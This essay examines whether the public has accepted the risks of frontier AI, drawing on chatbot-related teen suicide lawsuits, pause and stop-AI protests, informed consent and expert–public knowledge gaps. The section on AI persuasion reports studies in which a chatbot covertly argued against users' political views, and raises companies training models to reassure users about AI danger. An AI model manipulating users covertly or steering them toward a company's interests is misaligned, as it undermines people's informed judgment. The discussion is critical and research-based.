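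A year earlier, Garcia had told the Senate that the company would not let her see her son's last messages because it considered them trade secrets. Some parents may find it easier to forgive a company whose product failed than one that keeps a child's chats from his mother and then offers other children's chats for sale.

### How many teenagers does this affect?

In a 2025 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions, and more than half used them regularly. In a Pew survey that autumn, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 12% said they had used them for emotional support or advice.

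OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI counted more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the percentage had not changed, about 1.35 million people a week were having such conversations, most of them probably adults. OpenAI warns that these conversations are hard to detect and that its method flags some by mistake.

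This estimate does not show that ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal. In a 2023 government survey, about one in five American high school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service that many teenagers use will reach some who are in danger. Much therefore depends on how the chatbot answers them. OpenAI tested an updated model on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 91% of its answers met the company's standard, up from 77% for the previous version. Ordinary conversations are easier, but with so many users, even a very low failure rate would affect many people.

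Chatbots may also help some people. Of the 1,006 student users of the companion app Replika in a 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, 30 said it had helped stop their suicidal thoughts. A 2025 trial at Dartmouth found that symptoms of depression fell more among adults who used a purpose-built therapy chatbot for four weeks than among people on a waiting list. But a four-week study of nearly 1,000 adults by MIT and OpenAI found that the heaviest users of ChatGPT tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, though lonely people may simply use it more.

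None of these studies can settle whether companion chatbots help or harm teenagers. The students in the Replika study already used the app, and the study had no comparison group. The other two studies tested adults. A therapy chatbot that clinicians designed and monitored is also very different from a character that plays a teenager's girlfriend.

### Did the cases change public opinion?

Polls show little evidence that these cases eroded acceptance of AI companies. Pew's surveys found the same level of distrust in the companies in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, and in February 2026, six months after the Raines did. General concern about AI also hardly changed.

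Gallup's figures fit the claim better, because more Americans said in 2026 than in 2025 that AI did more harm than good. But the rise only brought the figure back to about where it had been in 2023, before either lawsuit. Young adults also have other reasons to turn against AI, including worries about finding a job.

Parents have the most direct reason to care, and their views may have changed without a visible shift in national averages. In Pew's autumn 2025 survey, most parents were comfortable with their teenagers using chatbots to look things up, but far fewer were comfortable with them seeking emotional support. Only about half thought their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. Without an earlier survey of parents for comparison, we cannot tell whether the lawsuits changed their minds about teenagers seeking emotional support from chatbots or they had always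 disliked the idea.

A pollster could measure the effect of the cases directly by giving a neutral account of the Raine case, including OpenAI's reply, to a random half of a large sample of parents. Both halves would then answer the same questions about chatbots for children, trust in AI companies and limits on the most capable models. Asking the parents again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

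### Why might a few deaths move people more than a larger risk?

Psychologists have long suspected that people care more about one named victim than about many unnamed ones. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people $5 and asked how much they would donate to fight hunger. Those who read about a seven-year-old girl named Rokia gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14.

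This "identifiable victim effect" may be weaker than its reputation suggests. In 2023, Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people and did not find the effect. An earlier review of many such studies found only a small average effect.

Other features of the teenage cases probably matter more than a name. The parents have transcripts of what the chatbot wrote. They can blame a particular company for particular design decisions and propose a remedy that most people understand, such as alerting a parent. Someone who warns that a future model might kill billions of people has no transcript, and experts disagree about whether that could happen.

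It is reasonable to give weight to harm that has already happened. But if the public acts only after it sees victims, it will act too late on a risk that could kill everyone, because no one would survive to bring a lawsuit. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction means about 8.3 million expected deaths.

### Product rules or limits on frontier models?

So far, anger over child safety has mostly produced rules about products. Garcia asked Congress to require age checks, safety testing and crisis procedures, to ban romantic or sensual chatbot output for children, and to protect families' right to sue. These measures would not necessarily stop a company from training a model capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

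Politicians can also support child safety while opposing broader limits. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order meant to remove state AI laws, but he directed his advisers in it to leave child safety laws in place when they drafted a national standard. Protecting children from chatbots is popular with both parties and places a relatively small burden on AI companies, so a government can do it to show that it is acting on AI.

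There are some signs of a wider effect. Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chaired the hearing at which Garcia testified, later co-sponsored two bills with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. One would ban AI companions for minors, and the other would make developers of the most advanced models submit them for government evaluation. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 also warned about AI agents that commit computer crimes or deceive their users. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa added a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents.

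Harm to children has led to broad safety laws before. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, many of them children. The next year Congress required companies to show that any new drug was safe before selling it, including drugs for adults. An equivalent rule for AI would cover every new model, but if training itself could be dangerous, the rule would need to apply before training.

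A more recent case is closer to the problem of catastrophic risk because the victims were not the chatbot's users, so parental controls on their own phones could not have protected them. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, including children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Families allege that OpenAI's safety staff had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier and urged the company to tell the police, but that its leaders refused. According to Edelson PC, which represents the families, OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Sam Altman has apologized.

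## Do protests to pause or stop AI show that acceptance has been withdrawn?

The protests show that some people reject frontier AI development, including a few who have been jailed or gone on hunger strike over it. The crowds are far too small to show that the public has withdrawn its acceptance, but their small size is also poor evidence that the public accepts the technology.

### How the movement began

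In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. No leading company paused, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, four months later.

The letter inspired the name of PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht that May, according to Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. The group holds only lawful protests and wants a global pause under an international agreement. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Joseph Miller, who runs the British branch, describes an agency that would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems. Any large enough group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman system.

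Two people involved in PauseAI, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to use civil disobedience. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Goldman, "I kicked them out." Kirchner and Reichstadter founded StopAI in 2024, which calls for a permanent global ban on developing superintelligence, as Levy (2025) reports in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*.

On February 22, 2025, StopAI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. Police told the protesters they could continue from the public sidewalk a few feet away, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. When they refused to move, police cited them and cut the chain.

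One of them, a retired engineering teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, planned to argue necessity, a defense that excuses a crime if it prevents a more serious harm. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that her lawyer had subpoenaed Sam Altman to give evidence, but the court quashed the subpoena. A jury convicted her in June 2026, and she received two weeks in jail. The news program Democracy Now! described her as probably the first person jailed for protesting the development of AI. (Police had booked Reichstadter into jail the previous December, but for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.)

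Reichstadter had also gone on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in September 2025. He wanted Dario Amodei to meet him, acknowledge that AI could end humanity, and call for a halt to its development. He ended the strike after 30 days without a response. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted for shorter periods outside Google DeepMind in London. They asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise to pause if other companies did too.

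In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and there is "strong public buy-in". The second condition is close to a demand for a social license. More than 100,000 people signed within months, including Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon.

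### What the groups want

| Group | Demand | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A global pause by treaty until developers can build advanced AI safely | Lawful marches, lobbying |
| StopAI | A permanent global ban on superintelligence | Blockades and other nonviolent direct action |
| Stop the AI Race | A promise from each company's chief executive to pause if all the others do | Marches |
| Irreplaceable | A freeze on AI development while the public and Congress set rules | Walkouts, petitions |
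| Pull the Plug | Binding citizens' assemblies and stricter regulation | Marches |

Stop the AI Race asks the least of companies. It wants each chief executive to promise to pause if every rival agrees to pause too, so nobody who makes the promise has to act until all the others have agreed. The promise would still be useful, because it would show which companies are racing only because their rivals are. The event page for the group's first San Francisco march says Hassabis told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that he was open to such a pause.

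### Violence near the movement

In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner, a StopAI leader, was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. He had allegedly assaulted another StopAI leader during an argument in which he suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

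On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home and set fire to a gate. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old Texan with attempted murder. The Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that police found him with a document about "our impending extinction".

The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum, and PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence. He had also asked on StopAI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and he stopped posting when someone told him it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

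Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticized such groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young followers. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing people who want a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. Weiss-Blatt may be right about the effect on a few followers, which is a good reason for campaigners to choose their words carefully. But a true warning can frighten someone into violence as easily as a false one, so the attack is not evidence either way about whether AI is dangerous.

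### How many people have marched?

London has had the largest marches. On February 28, 2026, PauseAI, Pull the Plug and other groups walked past the offices of several AI companies. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts the crowd at about 300 at its peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest ever to focus on AI. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands".

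PauseAI marched to Downing Street on November 21. *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026), from the Turkish news site Haberler, reported hundreds of people, while *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives about 1,000, which may be PauseAI's own figure. Two weeks later, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds of people along a similar route.

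Stop the AI Race listed 189 people as attending its San Francisco march on March 21, but Campbell (2026) reported "dozens" in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*. Hundreds marched between AI companies' offices on July 11, according to Hunter (2026) in *Photos*. Only about two dozen came to a rally outside a technology conference in September, according to Torrez (2026) in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.

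Irreplaceable held a national walkout on October 20. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists large partners, including National Nurses United and the Women's March. Activists rallied across 50 cities and college campuses, but the crowd outside OpenAI's office was again about two dozen people, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

The London marches have grown quickly. PauseAI UK's largest protest before mid-2025 drew fewer than 50 people. But Miller says attendance always depends heavily on how much work goes into organizing, and says one protest in February 2025 was small because he was too busy to prepare. A bigger crowd may therefore mean that more people are worried, or only that the organizers had more help.

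### What can a protest measure?

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that protesters try to convince onlookers of their worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. They can show worthiness by behaving soberly or bringing respected people along, and unity by chanting the same slogan. They can show numbers by filling streets or gathering signatures on petitions, and commitment by standing in the rain or risking arrest.

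In a 2017 study, Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian politicians television news reports of a demonstration, edited so that the protesters seemed more or less worthy, united, numerous and committed. Numbers and unity had the largest effect on what the politicians thought of the issue and what they planned to do about it.

Anti-AI protesters do best on commitment, as the hunger strikes and Kaufmyn's jail sentence show. The evidence of their worthiness is mixed. Eminent scientists share their fears, and more than 60 British politicians signed a PauseAI letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. But the attack on Altman's home has made some people suspicious of the whole movement.

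The protesters' lack of unity is a bigger weakness. At the February march, Transformer met people who feared extinction, illustrators angry that AI companies had copied their work, and many who were worried about data centers and water. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to the December march to demand regulation and democratic oversight, but did not mention a pause. Miller says PauseAI and Pull the Plug had equal numbers in February, so perhaps a little over half of the 300 marchers came for PauseAI. Counting every marcher as protesting against catastrophic risk would exaggerate that opposition.

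A broad coalition can also put people off. The writer Robin Sloan joined the July march because he admired the conditional-pause demand. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) says he would have stayed away from a protest against AI in general.

### How far are the marches from 3.5%?

Campaigners often cite a finding by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who worked with Maria Stephan to study 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns that took place between 1900 and 2006. None of the campaigns failed when at least 3.5% of the population took part at the campaign's peak.

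In the United Kingdom, 3.5% of the population is about 2.4 million people, or 2,400 times the highest count for PauseAI's November march. In the United States, it is about 12 million. Even if each of the 50 walkout sites had drawn 100 people, about four times the crowd at OpenAI, the total would have been 5,000, and the 3.5% figure is 2,400 times that.

Miller has described a scenario in which protests double in size every seven months, though he does not want anyone to take the number too seriously. At that rate, a crowd of 1,000 would take about six and a half years to reach 2.4 million.

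However, the 3.5% figure is a poor target for this movement. The campaigns in the study were trying to overthrow a government or win independence, not to change how companies develop a technology. Most of the successful ones never reached 3.5%. Chenoweth has since identified two campaigns that passed the threshold and failed, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011. The link between turnout and success may also arise partly because people join campaigns that already look likely to win.

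Even a very large march can fail to change government policy. About a million people marched in London against the invasion of Iraq in February 2003, and Britain joined the invasion a month later.

### Does disruption win or lose support?

Disruptive protest tends to make people like the protesters less, but it may help more moderate groups with the same cause. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments in which about 3,400 people read about or watched more or less extreme protests. Tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property reduced support for the movement, mainly because people found them immoral and identified less with the protesters.

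In two later experiments with about 2,800 people, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) described a movement with both a moderate and a radical group. People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

A British study found something similar outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose by about three percentage points, and it rose most among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The study had no comparison group that missed the news, so other events that week could explain part of the rise.

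Violence seems much riskier. Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and early 1970s and found that counties near nonviolent protests gave Democratic presidential candidates 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points more of the vote. Using rainfall, which keeps people indoors for reasons unrelated to politics, he estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points.

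None of these studies was about AI. If their results apply to AI protests, StopAI's blockades probably reduced its own support but may have made PauseAI look more reasonable. That benefit to PauseAI would depend on people telling the two groups apart, which they may not do. After the attack on Altman's home, reporters asked both groups about the same suspect.

### Do small crowds mean the public accepts AI?

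People readily march for other causes. Keenan (2026) reports in *More Than 250,000 March in London in Solidarity With Palestinians* an October crowd at least 250 times the size of PauseAI's largest. The outlet supports the cause and may have overstated the number, but such marches are clearly far bigger. In ControlAI's poll, 60% of British adults backed a ban on smarter-than-human AI, which would be about 33 million people. At most one in 33,000 of them joined the November march.

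But most people don't march for most of the things they want. For years, large majorities of Britons have told pollsters that they want the railways in public ownership. Hardly anyone has protested about it, but that didn't mean they were happy with private train companies.

People also have less reason to march against AI than against a war. They can see a war on the news every night, while the catastrophe that PauseAI fears has not happened. AI companies are hard to disrupt, too. Villagers can stop a mine by blocking its only road, but when StopAI blocked one office door, OpenAI's models kept running in data centers elsewhere. People who object to a nearby data center can do better by voting against it, as many Americans did in November 2026.

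Movements can also grow quickly from a small start. In August 1976, police arrested 18 people for walking onto the site of a planned nuclear power plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire. Nine months later, they arrested more than 1,400 there. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, about 200,000 people rallied against nuclear power in New York. Miller hopes for a similar surge after an AI disaster that people survive. Even so, one of Seabrook's two planned reactors opened in 1990. American utilities had also begun canceling reactors before Three Mile Island, largely because of rising costs and weaker demand.

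Comparing the AI protests to Seabrook also makes them look more likely to grow, because people mostly remember the small movements that did. In 2008 a few people sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a physics experiment near Geneva, because they feared it would destroy the Earth, but they never attracted many supporters.

Under the pyramid model, people withhold or withdraw their acceptance of a project when they act against it. By that test, perhaps a few thousand people in Britain and America have done so by protesting against frontier AI. The small crowds suggest that few others feel strongly enough to protest, but the polls and ballots show discontent that crowd sizes don't measure.

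A few thousand protesters could still matter a great deal if a company depended on them. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on a Pentagon AI project, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

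## Can people accept a risk they do not understand?

People can accept a risk without understanding everything about it, but only if they know what they are agreeing to, nobody has hidden important facts from them, and they could have refused. These conditions are not met for most of the people frontier AI might harm. Better disclosure would help, but people still would not know how large the catastrophic risk is, because nobody does.

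### Informed consent in medicine

For a long time, doctors decided what was best and expected patients to accept their decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how this practice gave way in the 20th century to the idea that patients should control their own care. In research, voluntary consent became essential under the Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors.

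Another reference article, also called *Informed Consent*, lists five elements. The doctor must disclose the relevant facts, and the patient must understand them, be mentally capable of deciding, choose voluntarily, and agree.

A doctor who does not mention a serious risk may have to pay for the harm. In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, a Scottish woman with diabetes, had a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor did not tell her, partly because she thought women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The baby was born with severe disabilities. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled for Montgomery, who received £5.25 million. The doctor should have told patients about the risk precisely because she thought it would change their decision.

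Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that a patient's consent can be valid even when she has not understood everything that the doctor ought to disclose. A patient who stops listening halfway through a list of rare side effects can still agree to an operation. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* adds that she does have to understand what she is authorizing. Doctors and researchers still have a duty to disclose, and Bromwich and Millum discuss a case from 1963 in which it was plainly violated, when researchers at a Brooklyn hospital injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them that the cells were cancerous. An AI company could therefore owe the public far more information than each person would need to understand.

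### Free, prior and informed consent

Free, prior and informed consent applies a similar idea to a whole people. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) says governments must consult Indigenous peoples to obtain their consent before approving projects that affect their land. Stuart and colleagues cite a version in which consent must last for the life of the project. Many scholars want to make the standard part of social license because it would give a right of refusal to communities too weak to stop a project by blocking a road.

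The declaration is not binding, though courts have sometimes enforced it. Many governments believe it requires them to consult communities but lets them make the final decision. In the 1990s Ecuador let an oil company explore the land of the Kichwa people of Sarayaku without consulting them, and the company later left more than a ton of explosives in their forest. In 2012 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Ecuador to deal with the explosives and pay the community about $1.3 million.

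Frontier AI does badly by both standards. Companies usually publish safety reports about new models when they release the models, after training is over. Nobody asks the people at risk whether they agree, and, like Hume's sleeping passenger, they have no way to leave.

The "informed" part is more complicated because the public does not know what experts know, outsiders do not know what the companies know, and nobody knows how large the risk is.

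### What experts know and the public does not

In 2024 Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions. It found the experts through lists of conference speakers and authors. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were much more positive about AI.

| Answer | Experts | Public |
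|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |

A third of the public was unsure whether AI would help or harm them. The public and the experts nearly agreed on regulation, and 56% of the experts were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

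Knowledge explains only part of the gap between experts' and the public's views of AI, so people might not like AI more if they knew more about it. The experts also chose to work in AI, and many earn their living from it. Among them, 63% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of women, though they presumably know much the same facts. Experts at universities were also more likely than those at private companies to have little or no confidence in AI companies (60% to 39%).

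The public may also underestimate the risk of disasters. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked people to estimate the chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion in damage by 2050. The public said 35%, compared with a median of 62% among experts and 70% among "superforecasters", people with strong records of accurate predictions.

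In an Australian survey of 933 people, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying. Experts estimate the risk is at least 4,000 times higher, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). The comparison is rough, because airlines have crash records and the AI figures are guesses. Still, someone who tolerates AI because she assumes it is as safe as a plane has accepted a much smaller risk than the one experts describe.

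### What only the companies know

AI companies know more than the public about how their unreleased models perform on dangerous tasks, how often safety measures fail, and how fast their research is going. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discussed this gap on a panel at a 2026 conference. According to Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026), one speaker wanted to do more to give the public "the inside view of how crazy fast this feels".

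For now, outsiders have to guess at the risk. When Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos model, some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters took this as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level of capability. They were judging the model by the company's behavior, much as a mine's neighbors might suspect a leak when they see its staff drinking bottled water.

Companies could close much, but not all, of this gap by publishing more. A full account of how a model helped to design a virus could help someone make one. Independent inspectors could see such results in private and report how serious they are. Patients already rely on a similar arrangement when they take a drug without reading the trial data. Inspection works only if people trust the inspectors and the company can't choose what the inspectors see.

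### What nobody knows

Expert estimates of catastrophic risk vary widely. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The 2026 forecasters were asked instead about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe.

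| Who answered | Estimate |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| Experts in 2026, if AI progress is slow | 2% by 2100 |
| Experts in 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 10% by 2100 |
| Concerned participants in the collaboration | 20% by 2100 |
| Skeptical participants in the collaboration | 0.12% by 2100 |

The concerned participants' estimate was about 170 times the skeptics', and neither side moved much toward the other during the project. Their track records don't settle who is right. The concerned participants were experts in the subject, and the skeptics were mostly superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that such groups did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Predicting events three years ahead is also very different from predicting whether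 humanity will survive the century.

Some researchers think these surveys do more harm than good. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought many of its questions assumed a doomer's point of view. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that people have misunderstood the method and underrated the survey as a result.

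In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. In mid-2024 they asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named keeping AI under control or in line with human values.

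These answers are more consistent with the AI Impacts results than they seem. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Researchers also differ in how much they know about the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety research were the least concerned. Knowing the research may make people more concerned, or people who are already worried may read more of it.

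### Does information make people more accepting?

The best evidence about AI suggests that hearing about catastrophic risk makes people more worried, but it comes from small or one-sided studies. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes at Harvard about why advanced AI could end humanity. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

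At a talk with an alarming title, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. These results suggest that newcomers are easier to persuade, but they are weak evidence about the wider public because the audience had chosen to attend and no comparison group heard a different speaker.

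In a better-controlled test, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. But reading headlines is hardly enough to make people informed.

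A deliberative poll informs people more thoroughly. Organizers survey a representative group, give it balanced briefing materials and time to discuss them, and survey it again. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll of 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The lab compared them with 273 Americans and 67 Coloradans who had not deliberated, which helps separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of the news. The poll was about a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, housing and health care, so the results are only weak evidence of whether informed people would accept a catastrophic risk.

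A month later the same lab ran a forum for Meta, Microsoft and four other companies, with 503 people in the United States and India. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both questions presuppose that companies will build the agents.

South Korea has used deliberation to decide whether a risky project should go ahead. In 2017 the government paused construction of two nuclear reactors and had 471 citizens study whether to finish them for about a month before a final weekend of discussion. In the first survey, 37% wanted to finish the reactors, 28% wanted to stop and 36% were undecided. By the end, 59.5% wanted to finish and 40.5% wanted to stop, and construction resumed. Most participants also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power.

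Information can also make people less willing to accept a technology. During Britain's 2003 public debate on genetically modified crops, 77 people met twice, two weeks apart, and looked into the subject in between. They became more doubtful about most uses of the crops. So informed people do not always accept a technology, and a company that expects education to win them over may be disappointed.

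*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that deliberative polls show what a better-informed public would think, which is a hypothetical opinion. Even a clear yes from such a poll would therefore not mean that the public had accepted the risk. If 500 people studied frontier AI for a month and accepted the risk, that would be a good reason to think the risk was acceptable, but everyone else would still not have agreed to it.

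### Can an AI model talk people into accepting AI?

Unlike a copper mine, an AI model can argue with the people it affects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted with an AI model or a human. In one, elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's agreement with British policies by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. AI also raised donations from a £1 bonus by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

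AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI model to human speed and message length, it did no better than the debaters did after extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true. People were also very bad at noticing false claims.

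These effects faded. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A poll taken just after a persuasive conversation would therefore overstate a company's social license.

Persuasion also depends on getting people to discuss the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support had moved by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance on that measure. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

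The covert approach failed partly because basic income rarely came up. Four in ten people in that group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. People who had more conversations that mentioned it were no more persuaded, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a full argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

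This is reassuring about secret campaigns, but less so about acceptance of AI itself. When a worried user asks a company's chatbot whether AI is dangerous, the company has no need to bring up the subject covertly. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive.

So far, models do not seem to downplay the danger. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 models from 33 developers estimated the risk at about 10% when asked the AI Impacts question. This gives outsiders a baseline, so they could ask why if one company's next model suddenly answered 0.1%. It isn't independent evidence about the risk, because models learn from what people have written, including earlier surveys.

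Acceptance that comes from a conversation with a chatbot can have value. If the chatbot described the risks accurately and the user could check what it said, she is better informed than before. If the company trained it to reassure people, her acceptance is worth no more than a patient's consent after the drug company's salesman has explained the side effects. An observer may be unable to tell these two cases apart, so acceptance counts for more when people have also heard from someone with nothing to gain from it. Opponents of AI can use persuasive chatbots too, so refusal should be judged the same way.

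### Can anyone accept a risk of unknown size?

People often take risks that nobody can measure. The first people to try a new drug volunteer knowing that animal tests may mislead. In 2006 six healthy men in London took a drug called TGN1412 and became critically ill within hours, though all survived. Nobody could have told them the odds beforehand, but a volunteer can understand and accept that no human has ever taken a drug. By analogy, a person who knows that expert estimates of the risk from AI run from almost nothing to 20% or more understands the situation about as well as anyone can.

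People can also make this decision while uncertain about the size of the risk. Suppose a woman would accept at most a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2100 in return for what AI might do for medicine. If she gives equal weight to the concerned and skeptical groups in the adversarial collaboration, her estimate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.12%, or about 10%, which is ten times her limit. For her estimate to fall to 1%, she would have to be about 96% sure that the skeptics were right. Someone with a fatal disease might accept 10% without being confused or irrational.

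One objection to comparing frontier AI with drug trials is that trials make an unknown risk tolerable by limiting it. Only a few people take the drug, an independent committee reviews the plan, and volunteers can drop out. After the TGN1412 disaster, European regulators advised researchers to leave time between the first doses, so that a bad reaction would show up before everyone had taken the drug. The volunteers' consent depends on these limits. A catastrophe caused by frontier AI might have none of them, since it could affect everyone at once and nobody could drop out.

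Saying yes to an unknown risk can also hide a disagreement. One person may accept frontier AI because he thinks the danger is about 0.1%, and another because she thinks it is 10% but worth it. If the true figure turned out to be 10%, he could fairly say he had never accepted a risk that large.

People can agree to an unknown risk to themselves, provided they know it is unknown, as the argument for acceptance holds. But this doesn't show that the public has agreed to the risk from frontier AI. Most people have never been shown the range of estimates, and the companies have not yet made public some of what people would need to know.

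### Does ignorance undermine refusal too?

People who don't know enough to accept frontier AI may not know enough to reject it either. Someone who wants a ban because of a film about killer robots is no better informed than someone who is unconcerned because the chatbot is useful. Both opinions are weak evidence about whether AI is worth the risk.

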